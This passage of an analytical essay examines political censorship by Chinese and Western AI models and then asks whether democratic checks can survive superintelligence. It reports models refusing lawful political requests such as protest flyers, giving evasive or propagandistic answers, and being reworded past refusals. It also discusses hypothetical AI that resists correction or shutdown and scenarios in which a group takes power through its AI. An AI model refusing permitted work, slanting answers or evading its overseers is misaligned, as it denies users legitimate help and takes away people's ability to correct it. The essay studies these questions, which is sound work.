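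Liu and colleagues point out that this caution may hurt the government too. Rulers can learn about corruption and failed policies from public criticism, which is one reason for censors to tolerate some of it. A model that refuses to help write the criticism deprives the government of that information.

Counting refusals can miss much of the censorship. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models evaded 23% of the political requests without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, a 2026 study that looked at how models framed their answers, found Chinese Communist Party propaganda in 94% of the answers one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave to Chinese political questions, and in 78% of DeepSeek's. GLM-4-9B, from Zhipu (now Z.ai), answered 88% of the questions accurately, refused 12% and gave no propaganda. A company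 subject to Chinese rules can therefore still build a fairly truthful model, although this result doesn't show how a public chatbot built on GLM-4-9B would behave.

### What is in the weights and what the service adds

DeepSeek's official app can censor answers about forbidden subjects in two ways. The model may have learned in training to refuse or to repeat the official position. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also describes separate filters on DeepSeek's servers that can interrupt or overwrite an answer. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers sent 646 sensitive prompts to DeepSeek's own service, and some returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

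In manual tests, Pan and Xu also saw the service delete whole conversations, and they warn that repeatedly asking blocked questions may lead to a suspended account. The national standard requires companies to announce a limit on forbidden inputs and to take measures, such as suspending service, against users who exceed it.

Running a model's weights outside the provider's servers removes the provider's filters but may not remove censorship learned in training. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is mixed. *R1dacted* (2025) found censorship in the model itself, and American government testers also found it in DeepSeek's weights. But in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon answered 100 sensitive questions about China much as other companies' models did, while DeepSeek's version did not. Amazon may have altered its copy, or the two papers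 may have used different kinds of question.

*R1dacted* also shows how much censorship can vary between two models from one company. DeepSeek-V3, running on Microsoft's cloud, censored only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that is linked to Chinese government positions. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, other groups have edited or retrained R1 to answer political questions, with little loss of ability. A person with the weights and enough skill can therefore remove even the censorship that came from training, but someone using the official app can't.

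The Chinese standard covers both the weights and the service. The 90% pass mark applies to the model's unfiltered output, so a company can't rely on server filters alone. The company must also screen its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

The standard also covers models that run on a phone instead of the company's servers. The company must include a keyword filter, update it whenever the phone goes online, and keep safety logs that the phone can upload or export. Three of the services filed in September and October 2026 were for phones.

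### American and European models refuse too

Western models also refuse to criticise some governments. Meta's Oversight Board, in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five were the United States, Britain, Japan, Taiwan and Chile. The board sent its requests in English from Australia to models on cloud services based mainly in the United States, and turned off those services' extra filters.

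| Model | Refused for the five restrictive places | Refused for the five freer places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 refused more often than DeepSeek-V3, even though no Chinese law applied to the person asking. Claude refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and wrote all five against Donald Trump. Another table in the board's report implies different rates for the freer places, so small differences in these figures mean little. The test may make DeepSeek look less restrictive than it is, because it used only English and left out the filters on the company's own service.

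The board couldn't tell why the American models behaved like this. The models sometimes cited foreign laws or the safety of protesters, but models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused nearly half of the requests about Taiwan, where speech is strongly protected, so deference to local law can't be the whole explanation.

Other tests show a wider gap between Chinese and Western models. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* measured how much refusal rates rose on sensitive questions about Chinese politics across 38 models. They rose by 74 percentage points for Baidu's ERNIE and one Qwen model, but changed by no more than 10 points for the leading American models and France's Mistral Medium. The two groups still overlapped, because the rate rose by 38 points for Amazon's Nova and only 10 to 20 for DeepSeek v3.1.

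Chinese and American models differ most clearly in how they treat lawful political activity inside China. When Liu and colleagues asked for help with plainly harmful projects, such as rigging an election, politics seemed to increase the Chinese models' caution more than the American models'. But that difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

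Chinese government censorship can also influence Western models through their training data, without the government giving the companies any orders. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* that compared models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The researchers then trained a Llama model on 6,400 news items scripted by the Chinese state, and its answers became more favourable to Beijing nearly 80% of the time.

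Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. The American models differed significantly from one another over progressive values. The Chinese models differed according to whether they were meant for users in China or abroad.

### Social stability and dangerous use

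Article 1 of the measures, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists the government's aims as promoting the healthy development of generative AI, safeguarding national security and the public interest, and protecting the rights of citizens and organisations. The ban on undermining social stability follows from this view of security. A supporter could argue that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might spread a false rumour or ethnic hatred faster than any newspaper, and that correcting it afterwards would be too late.

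Some of the rules would be uncontroversial in a democracy. Companies must get consent before training on personal information and let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, for example within four clicks. They must also let parents limit how long children use a service. But preventing rumours or hatred doesn't require a model to refuse help with a peaceful petition, especially one that supports the government.

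The rules are less clearly aimed at catastrophic misuse. Biological weapons and cyberattacks are not among the 31 listed risks, though a company could treat them as threats to national security or as other illegal content. A model that refused questions about Tiananmen Square but helped with malware could therefore score well on the tests. SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 show this is a realistic concern, at least for models that people run outside the company's service. When Moonshot cut the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it used a more direct safeguard than anything on the list.

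There is some evidence that Chinese models are harder to misuse for propaganda. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, they complied less often than most Western models. To find out why, the researchers gave the models 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. They concluded that political censorship, which can block true claims about China as well as false ones, explained part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models.

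In the first phase of a 2026 campaign, the regulator took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million items of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). These figures aren't evidence of safety, because they don't separate fraud and malware from political speech or show that harm has fallen.

The restrictions may also do little to stop determined people. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and got the help they wanted in 74.5% of cases. This result is preliminary and covers only political requests, so it may not apply to malware.

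### Many providers and many rule-makers

Competition still helps Chinese users when companies interpret the rules differently. If the refusals that Pan and Xu measured were independent, all four Chinese models would refuse the same question only 0.7% of the time. The models probably refuse many of the same questions, so the true figure is likely much higher. An answer may also be false or slanted, and a user who doesn't already know who Liu Xiaobo was has no reason to try a second model after reading that he was a Japanese scientist.

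A common rule makes each additional provider less useful. If ten companies each refused 30% of harmless questions because of unrelated mistakes, all ten would refuse the same question only about once in 170,000 times. But if the state forbids the subject and each company meets the 95% refusal target, all ten would refuse about 60% of the time, even if their failures were independent. At least one filter would fail the other 40% of the time, but companies update their keyword lists every week.

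In the Oversight Board's test, Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer it was asked for. An American whom Claude refuses can therefore go to Grok, because xAI sets its own policy on political flyers. A Chinese company that copied that policy would risk failing its security assessment. The United States has several rule-makers for political speech by AI, but a single rule-maker governs China's many providers on the most sensitive subjects.

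Chinese users have few ways around that rule-maker. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and Apple's filing shows that a foreign brand doesn't exempt a service from the rules. Running and altering an open-weight model is one way, but probably few of the 700 million users could do it.

Users also can't easily contest a refusal. The standard requires companies to accept complaints and set a deadline for handling them, which may help if a filter wrongly blocks a recipe or a travel question. But companies can't waive rules set by the state, and users can't vote out the government that made them. On the republican view of freedom, this lack of control is domination, and more accurate filters would not end it.

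Competition gives companies a reason to lower prices, protect customers' data and stop blocking questions about the Great Wall. But even if another hundred companies filed services next month, none could lawfully offer the public a chatbot that would write a call to end one-party rule.

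## Whether liberal checks can survive AI more capable than the people it serves

Unlike people in China, people in a democracy can vote out the government that writes the rules for their chatbots. They also have courts, a free press and a choice of companies. Michael Dickens argues that superintelligence would by default make these protections worthless, even if the AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

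In his example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, builds the first superintelligence, and the head of the project decides to seize power. The president sends the army to capture the data centres, but the AI defeats the army. Congress orders the agency to hand over the AI, and the agency refuses. People might keep their rights afterwards, but only because the head of the project chose to leave them alone, like the slave with a kindly master.

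### The argument that superintelligence ends liberal democracy

The argument has five premises, and two of them depend on a fast or concentrated jump in capability.

| | Premise | Does it depend on a jump? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liberal democracy lasts because nobody is strong enough to overpower everyone else | No |
| 2 | Superintelligence can defeat any army or government that has nothing comparable | No |
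| 3 | One small group controls the superintelligence, and nobody else has anything comparable | Yes, a concentrated one |
| 4 | The group's lead becomes overwhelming before anyone can catch up or intervene | Yes, a fast one |
| 5 | The AI obeys the group even when its orders are illegal | No |

If all five are true, people keep their rights only as long as whoever controls the AI allows it, whether that group works for a democracy or a dictatorship.

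Dickens sees two ways out. The first is that progress is slow and many people have powerful AI, so no group gets the lead it needs. He thinks counting on this would be very risky, because frontier models need enormous data centres and the leading companies are trying to build AI that improves itself. The second is an AI that refuses any order to violate people's civil liberties. That AI would then hold the final power, and its trainers would have chosen its values. A law could make the trainers open their training to auditors, but it would have to take effect before they became powerful enough to ignore it. An AI that protected liberal democracy forever might also stop people from replacing it with something better.

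The faster AI improves, the bigger the advantage a given lead provides. If models doubled in quality every year, a three-month lead would make the best closed model about 19% better than the best open one. If they doubled every week, the same lead would make it about 8,000 times better.

Some forecasters expect very fast progress. Zvi reports in *AI #194* that after METR's November 2026 findings on how much AI speeds up AI research, Daniel Kokotajlo's main scenario had an intelligence explosion in 2027. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". Zvi agreed that the risk was substantial but thought many people had changed their forecasts too much. These forecasts support the premise about speed more than the one about concentration, since several companies might reach the same point at the same time.

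*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AGI may first emerge from many less capable agents working together. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find the company's filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse the trends and a fourth could coordinate them. If AGI arrived this way, it might not be under any single company's control at first. But it could still arrive suddenly if someone introduced a much better program for dividing up the work, and that program's owner might then gain the lead Dickens fears.

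### The case for liberalism from history

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx. Marx saw real dangers in industrialisation, including low wages and the concentration of wealth and power, and concluded that only a new kind of society could solve them. Instead, markets produced jobs nobody had imagined, such as ultrasound technician, and voters created the welfare state. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy have since survived electrification, nuclear weapons and the internet, and that people can adapt them to AI too.

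Liberal checks might have to change radically to survive AI more capable than people. If every AI had a vote, for example, whoever could buy the most compute could run enough AIs to win every election. To prevent this, a constitution could deny votes to AIs that serve a particular person, cap the share of votes that AIs hold, or limit how fast they multiply.

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that anyone could gain complete control. No institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance, and they see no obvious path to it from a democracy with elections, separated powers and individual rights. But Dickens's story about DARPA describes one such path, and the lack of a precedent for such dominance is weak evidence when the technology is also unprecedented.

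### If rulers no longer need workers or soldiers

The industrial revolution changed what rulers needed people for, but rulers still needed them to work in factories and fight in armies. If AI and robots did both jobs, two of the mechanisms Goldstein and Salib rely on would become weaker.

One check is the threat of revolt. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the rich share their wealth to avoid a revolution. The poor expect them to break a promise to share once the danger has passed, so the rich make it credible by giving everyone a vote, which is hard to take back. Suppose the rich own $100 billion and would lose it all in a successful revolution. If a revolt has a 30% chance of success, preventing it is worth up to $30 billion to them. If automated police cut that chance to 1%, preventing it is worth only up to $1 billion.

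People who already have the vote are in a better position, because a ruler would have to take it from them. But Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats a coup as difficult, and coups are difficult partly because soldiers can refuse to take part.

The other mechanism is a leader's need for supporters. A president who has $10 billion to spend and needs 50 million votes can give each voter only $200, so it makes more sense to build roads and schools that everyone can use. A dictator with the same budget who needs only 500 officers can give each one $20 million. If robots replaced most of the officers, the dictator might need to satisfy only a few engineers.

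Goldstein and Salib offer two replies to the possibility that AI could make revolt hopeless. New technology might give ordinary citizens cheap and powerful weapons, so rulers would have more reason to fear them. AI agents might also have goals of their own and demand a share of the wealth. But the weapons are those of Bostrom's vulnerable world, which filters are supposed to keep people from getting, so a society with good filters would lose this protection. Independent AI agents would help people only if the two groups wanted similar things, and an AI loyal to the ruler would not bargain at all.

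*Gradual Disempowerment* warns that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to listen to its citizens. The usual comparison is with oil states, whose governments own the oil and need few people to extract it. Goldstein and Salib reply that if citizens owned the AIs, the government would depend on those citizens for its taxes, and the citizens could threaten to stop production.

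A company's threat to withhold AI labour is weaker than a strike. A government can't dig coal without miners, but it could seize a data centre and keep the AI running. Goldstein and Salib say that if one private company owned all the AI labour, voters could easily expropriate it. A dictator with loyal robots might be able to do so just as easily.

Democracy did not always survive industrialisation. Italy and Germany became dictatorships between the world wars, and democracy returned only after foreign armies defeated them. Foreign armies could not defeat a government whose AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage.

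Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that much depends on who owns the AI. If several companies compete fiercely, or cheap models can do most valuable work, rulers still need many people's cooperation and history is a reasonable guide, but it is a poor one if a government owns the one dominant AGI. The dispute with Dickens therefore depends largely on how concentrated the jump in capability is.

### Two ways out of the narrow corridor

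Bullock and colleagues, following Acemoglu and Robinson, describe a narrow corridor between a "despotic Leviathan", a state too strong for its citizens to control, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. A country could leave this corridor even without one dominant AGI.

Automating officials' decisions could push a country towards despotism even without more surveillance. Suppose a minister wants the tax office to harass opposition donors. Today an inspector might refuse, or tell a journalist. If an AI chooses whom to investigate, the minister may only need to change one instruction, and there may be no inspector left to object.

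The state would become too weak to keep a country in the corridor if companies, criminals or wealthy individuals gained AGI much faster than the government did. They could hide income from tax inspectors, outwit regulators and provide their own security. Citizens might also lose respect for a government that worked far less well than its private rivals.

Freedom is at risk when the state is too strong or too weak, and a measure that reduces one risk, such as compulsory filters, can increase the other. Bullock and colleagues therefore want to strengthen both state and society, with privacy technology, human oversight of automated agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. These changes take time, and AI might advance too quickly to allow for them.

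### Many centres of authority

Polycentric governance spreads power among many bodies that work at different scales and have overlapping responsibilities. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that some communities had successfully managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation water for centuries, though many others had failed. Many economists had expected people to ruin such resources unless the state or a private owner took charge.

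Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* describes what the lasting arrangements for sharing a resource had in common. The people who used the resource made the rules and lived with the consequences. They noticed violations during their ordinary work and had several ways to enforce the rules in case one failed. In eastern Spain, for example, local associations of farmers share the water in each canal. Their disputes go to a tribunal that has met outside Valencia Cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries.

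The essay argues that decentralisation doesn't work without a higher body of this kind. If many communities decided to build their own small AI models, someone would have to pay for the compute, set common technical standards and settle disputes about data. The communities lack the money, expertise and legal authority to do this by voluntary agreement. One reader of the essay went further and called for an authority that can override local preferences.

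The essay proposes leaving most decisions about AI to bodies that know the field where it is used. Cancer doctors find out which uses of AI are safe by treating patients, and a central regulator can't have that knowledge in advance. A licensing body, an insurer and a hospital's purchasing department could each reject a bad system, so an AI company would have to satisfy all of them. States would deal with problems that no profession can handle, such as protecting frontier models from theft and setting limits on dangerous capabilities.

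The essay concedes that these bodies can't change who makes the best models. Another reader pointed out that professionals may have selfish reasons to reject AI, just as taxi drivers would have selfish reasons to ban driverless cars. Ostrom's farmers could also learn from their mistakes, because someone who took too much water one summer could take less the next. Nobody can correct a mistake that releases a deadly pathogen, which is a good reason to control the most dangerous capabilities centrally.

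### A federal constitution for AI

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a more detailed division of power. It treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. By this it means that others have to adapt to the systems' decisions and can't easily avoid them, not that the systems are conscious or have rights. For example, an automated fraud-detection system used by Britain's welfare department wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest the results.

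One proposal would spread some powers over AI among many bodies and keep others at the centre. Its model is the United States Constitution, which divides power between the states and the federal government.

| Powers spread among many | Powers and duties at the centre |
|---|---|
| Local communities can veto an AI system | Independent inspectors can demand evidence and punish violations |
| Open-source, public and private developers compete | The public has AI infrastructure that companies don't control |
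| People can override AI in high-stakes decisions | AI may not decide certain matters at all, such as criminal sentences or asylum |
| An AI system's authority expires unless people renew it | Whoever deploys an AI must act in the interests of the people it affects |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would judge the results by "aspiration", which is people's freedom to pursue their aims and try new things, and "stability", which includes a balance of power. A country with stability but little aspiration would be orderly but stagnant, and one with aspiration but little stability would risk collapse. Governments could track aspiration through the number of new companies, the spread of compute and public trust, and stability through market concentration and how well accountability works. If an indicator crossed a limit, governments would centralise or decentralise power in response.

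The paper doesn't set those limits, and some of the indicators could mislead. For example, the number of new companies might keep rising while one developer secretly built a model far ahead of all the others. The paper also warns that a federal system can produce many committees but few decisions. A deeper difficulty is that inspectors and local communities can restrain an AI only if they understand what it is doing.

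### Six conditions for legitimate authority

Rost (2026) writes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. Rost then considers a superintelligence with limited public authority, for example to check whether countries are complying with a treaty. A constitution would restrict its powers, people could suspend or replace it, and its authority would lapse unless they renewed it. Rost also assumes that the AI tries to do its job, but the arrangement still has trouble meeting all six of Rost's conditions.

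| Condition | What it requires | The problem with a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | People can judge the reasons for its decisions | They may not be able to follow its reasoning even if they can see all of it |
| Accountability | It must justify itself to a body that can punish it | The body can't tell whether the justification is good |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | It could resist if it wanted to |
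| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | It could interfere with them whatever the rules say |
| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | It does almost everything better, so its role keeps growing |
| Resilience | Society can cope if it fails | Everyone depends on one system |

Rost thinks technical progress might solve the problems with accountability and corrigibility, and that better institutions might solve those with subsidiarity and resilience. Legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory.

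Non-domination is hard to achieve under a superintelligence because the usual republican remedy is to reform an institution. If a central bank abuses its independence, legislators can ask their own economists for advice, replace its leaders and narrow its powers. A superintelligence's power would come from its abilities as well as its legal position, and changing the law would leave those abilities intact. The right to switch it off would be of little use if it could outwit everyone who held that right.

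Rost also argues that a large gap in ability would make separate checks fail together. Suppose an auditor, a legislature and a court each miss one abuse in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all rely on understanding the AI's reasoning, and nobody can understand it in one case in ten, at least one abuse in ten gets past all three.

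One could object that Rost applies these standards from democratic theory to something that could never meet them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so not everything fails under the framework. A more serious limitation is that Rost considers only one superintelligence. Rost accepts that several with different goals might restrain one another if they didn't cooperate against people.

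### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Leaders of AI companies argued in November 2026 about whether people should ever give AI this kind of authority. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also noted that Dario Amodei had said of life-critical decisions in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

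Three days earlier, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control of the future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes much of his post. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but says that even if it is true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

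He distinguishes between an AI that governs and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Castro (2026) suggests in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the leaders may disagree less than their words imply. They all say that people should stay in control, while selling products that do more and more work without human help. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. His own company, Anthropic, has told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

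The harder practical question is whether handing many separate tasks to AI could add up to government by AI. Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes how this might happen in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published as his personal view. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates money better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so competition pushes the owners to stop intervening. If the same thing happens throughout the economy, people lose control of the economy without deciding to give it up. Ball opposes this outcome. In the lecture that the essay came from, he said that people in the industry agree that it is inevitable, not that it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)).

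Rost describes the same process in government. A legislature sees that an AI does one job well and gives it another. Each decision is democratic, but after enough of them the legislature has little left to decide. Filtering is an early example, since classifiers already decide without human approval which questions Fable 5 may answer. Whether that amounts to governing depends on who writes the rules and whether people can change them.

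Few detailed plans exist for stopping at the right point. Goldstein and Salib would let a superintelligence propose policies and argue for them in public, but give it no power to impose them. Boaz Barak suggests using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI while limiting the rate of progress. According to Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce that limit. Zvi thinks every alternative to a handover is either unstable or worse, except not building superintelligence.

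### What each theory predicts about filters

None of these theories comes with a forecast about companies that filter and route requests, but each of them implies one.

| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence ends liberal democracy (Dickens) | Once one group's AI is stronger than everyone else's combined, nobody can make that group change its filters | The group defies a court order about its filters, and others force it to comply |
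| Liberal institutions adapt (Goldstein and Salib) | If filters block lawful uses that most voters want, laws, courts or competitors restore them within two elections | Most voters still object after two elections, but the blocks remain |
| The narrow corridor (Bullock and colleagues) | If a government can give companies secret orders that no court reviews, the forbidden subjects spread from weapons to politics | Such a government keeps to catastrophic misuse for ten years |
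| Many centres under a higher body (Cosmos Institute) | Rules written by doctors block fewer harmless medical questions than a central list does, and let through no more dangerous ones | A trial finds that the doctors' rules do no better |
| A federal constitution (Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues) | Users get more wrongful blocks reversed where independent inspectors have legal powers than where companies review themselves | The inspectors make no difference |
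| Minds too unequal for oversight (Rost) | As models improve, auditors, appeal panels and courts increasingly miss the same faults | Their mistakes remain largely independent |

The periods of two elections and ten years are arbitrary, but someone has to set them in advance. Otherwise a defender of the theory could always ask for more time.

Researchers could start testing Rost's prediction now by planting 1,000 faults in copies of a filter and asking three separate teams to find them. One fault might be a hidden rule that sends one party's supporters to a weaker model. If each team missed 100 faults and their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same fault about once. If all three missed the same 50 faults, the combined check would miss about 50 times as many as expected. Repeating the test with more capable models would show whether the overlap was growing.

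Dickens's prediction is much harder to test. Even if a group with an overwhelming lead obeyed every court order, that wouldn't refute him, because he expects rights to last as long as the group chooses to respect them. Only a failed attempt to defy the courts would count against him, and a successful one would confirm his prediction too late for anyone to act on it. Outsiders can check some of his premises sooner by measuring how far ahead the leading developer is and testing whether its models refuse illegal orders from their own company.
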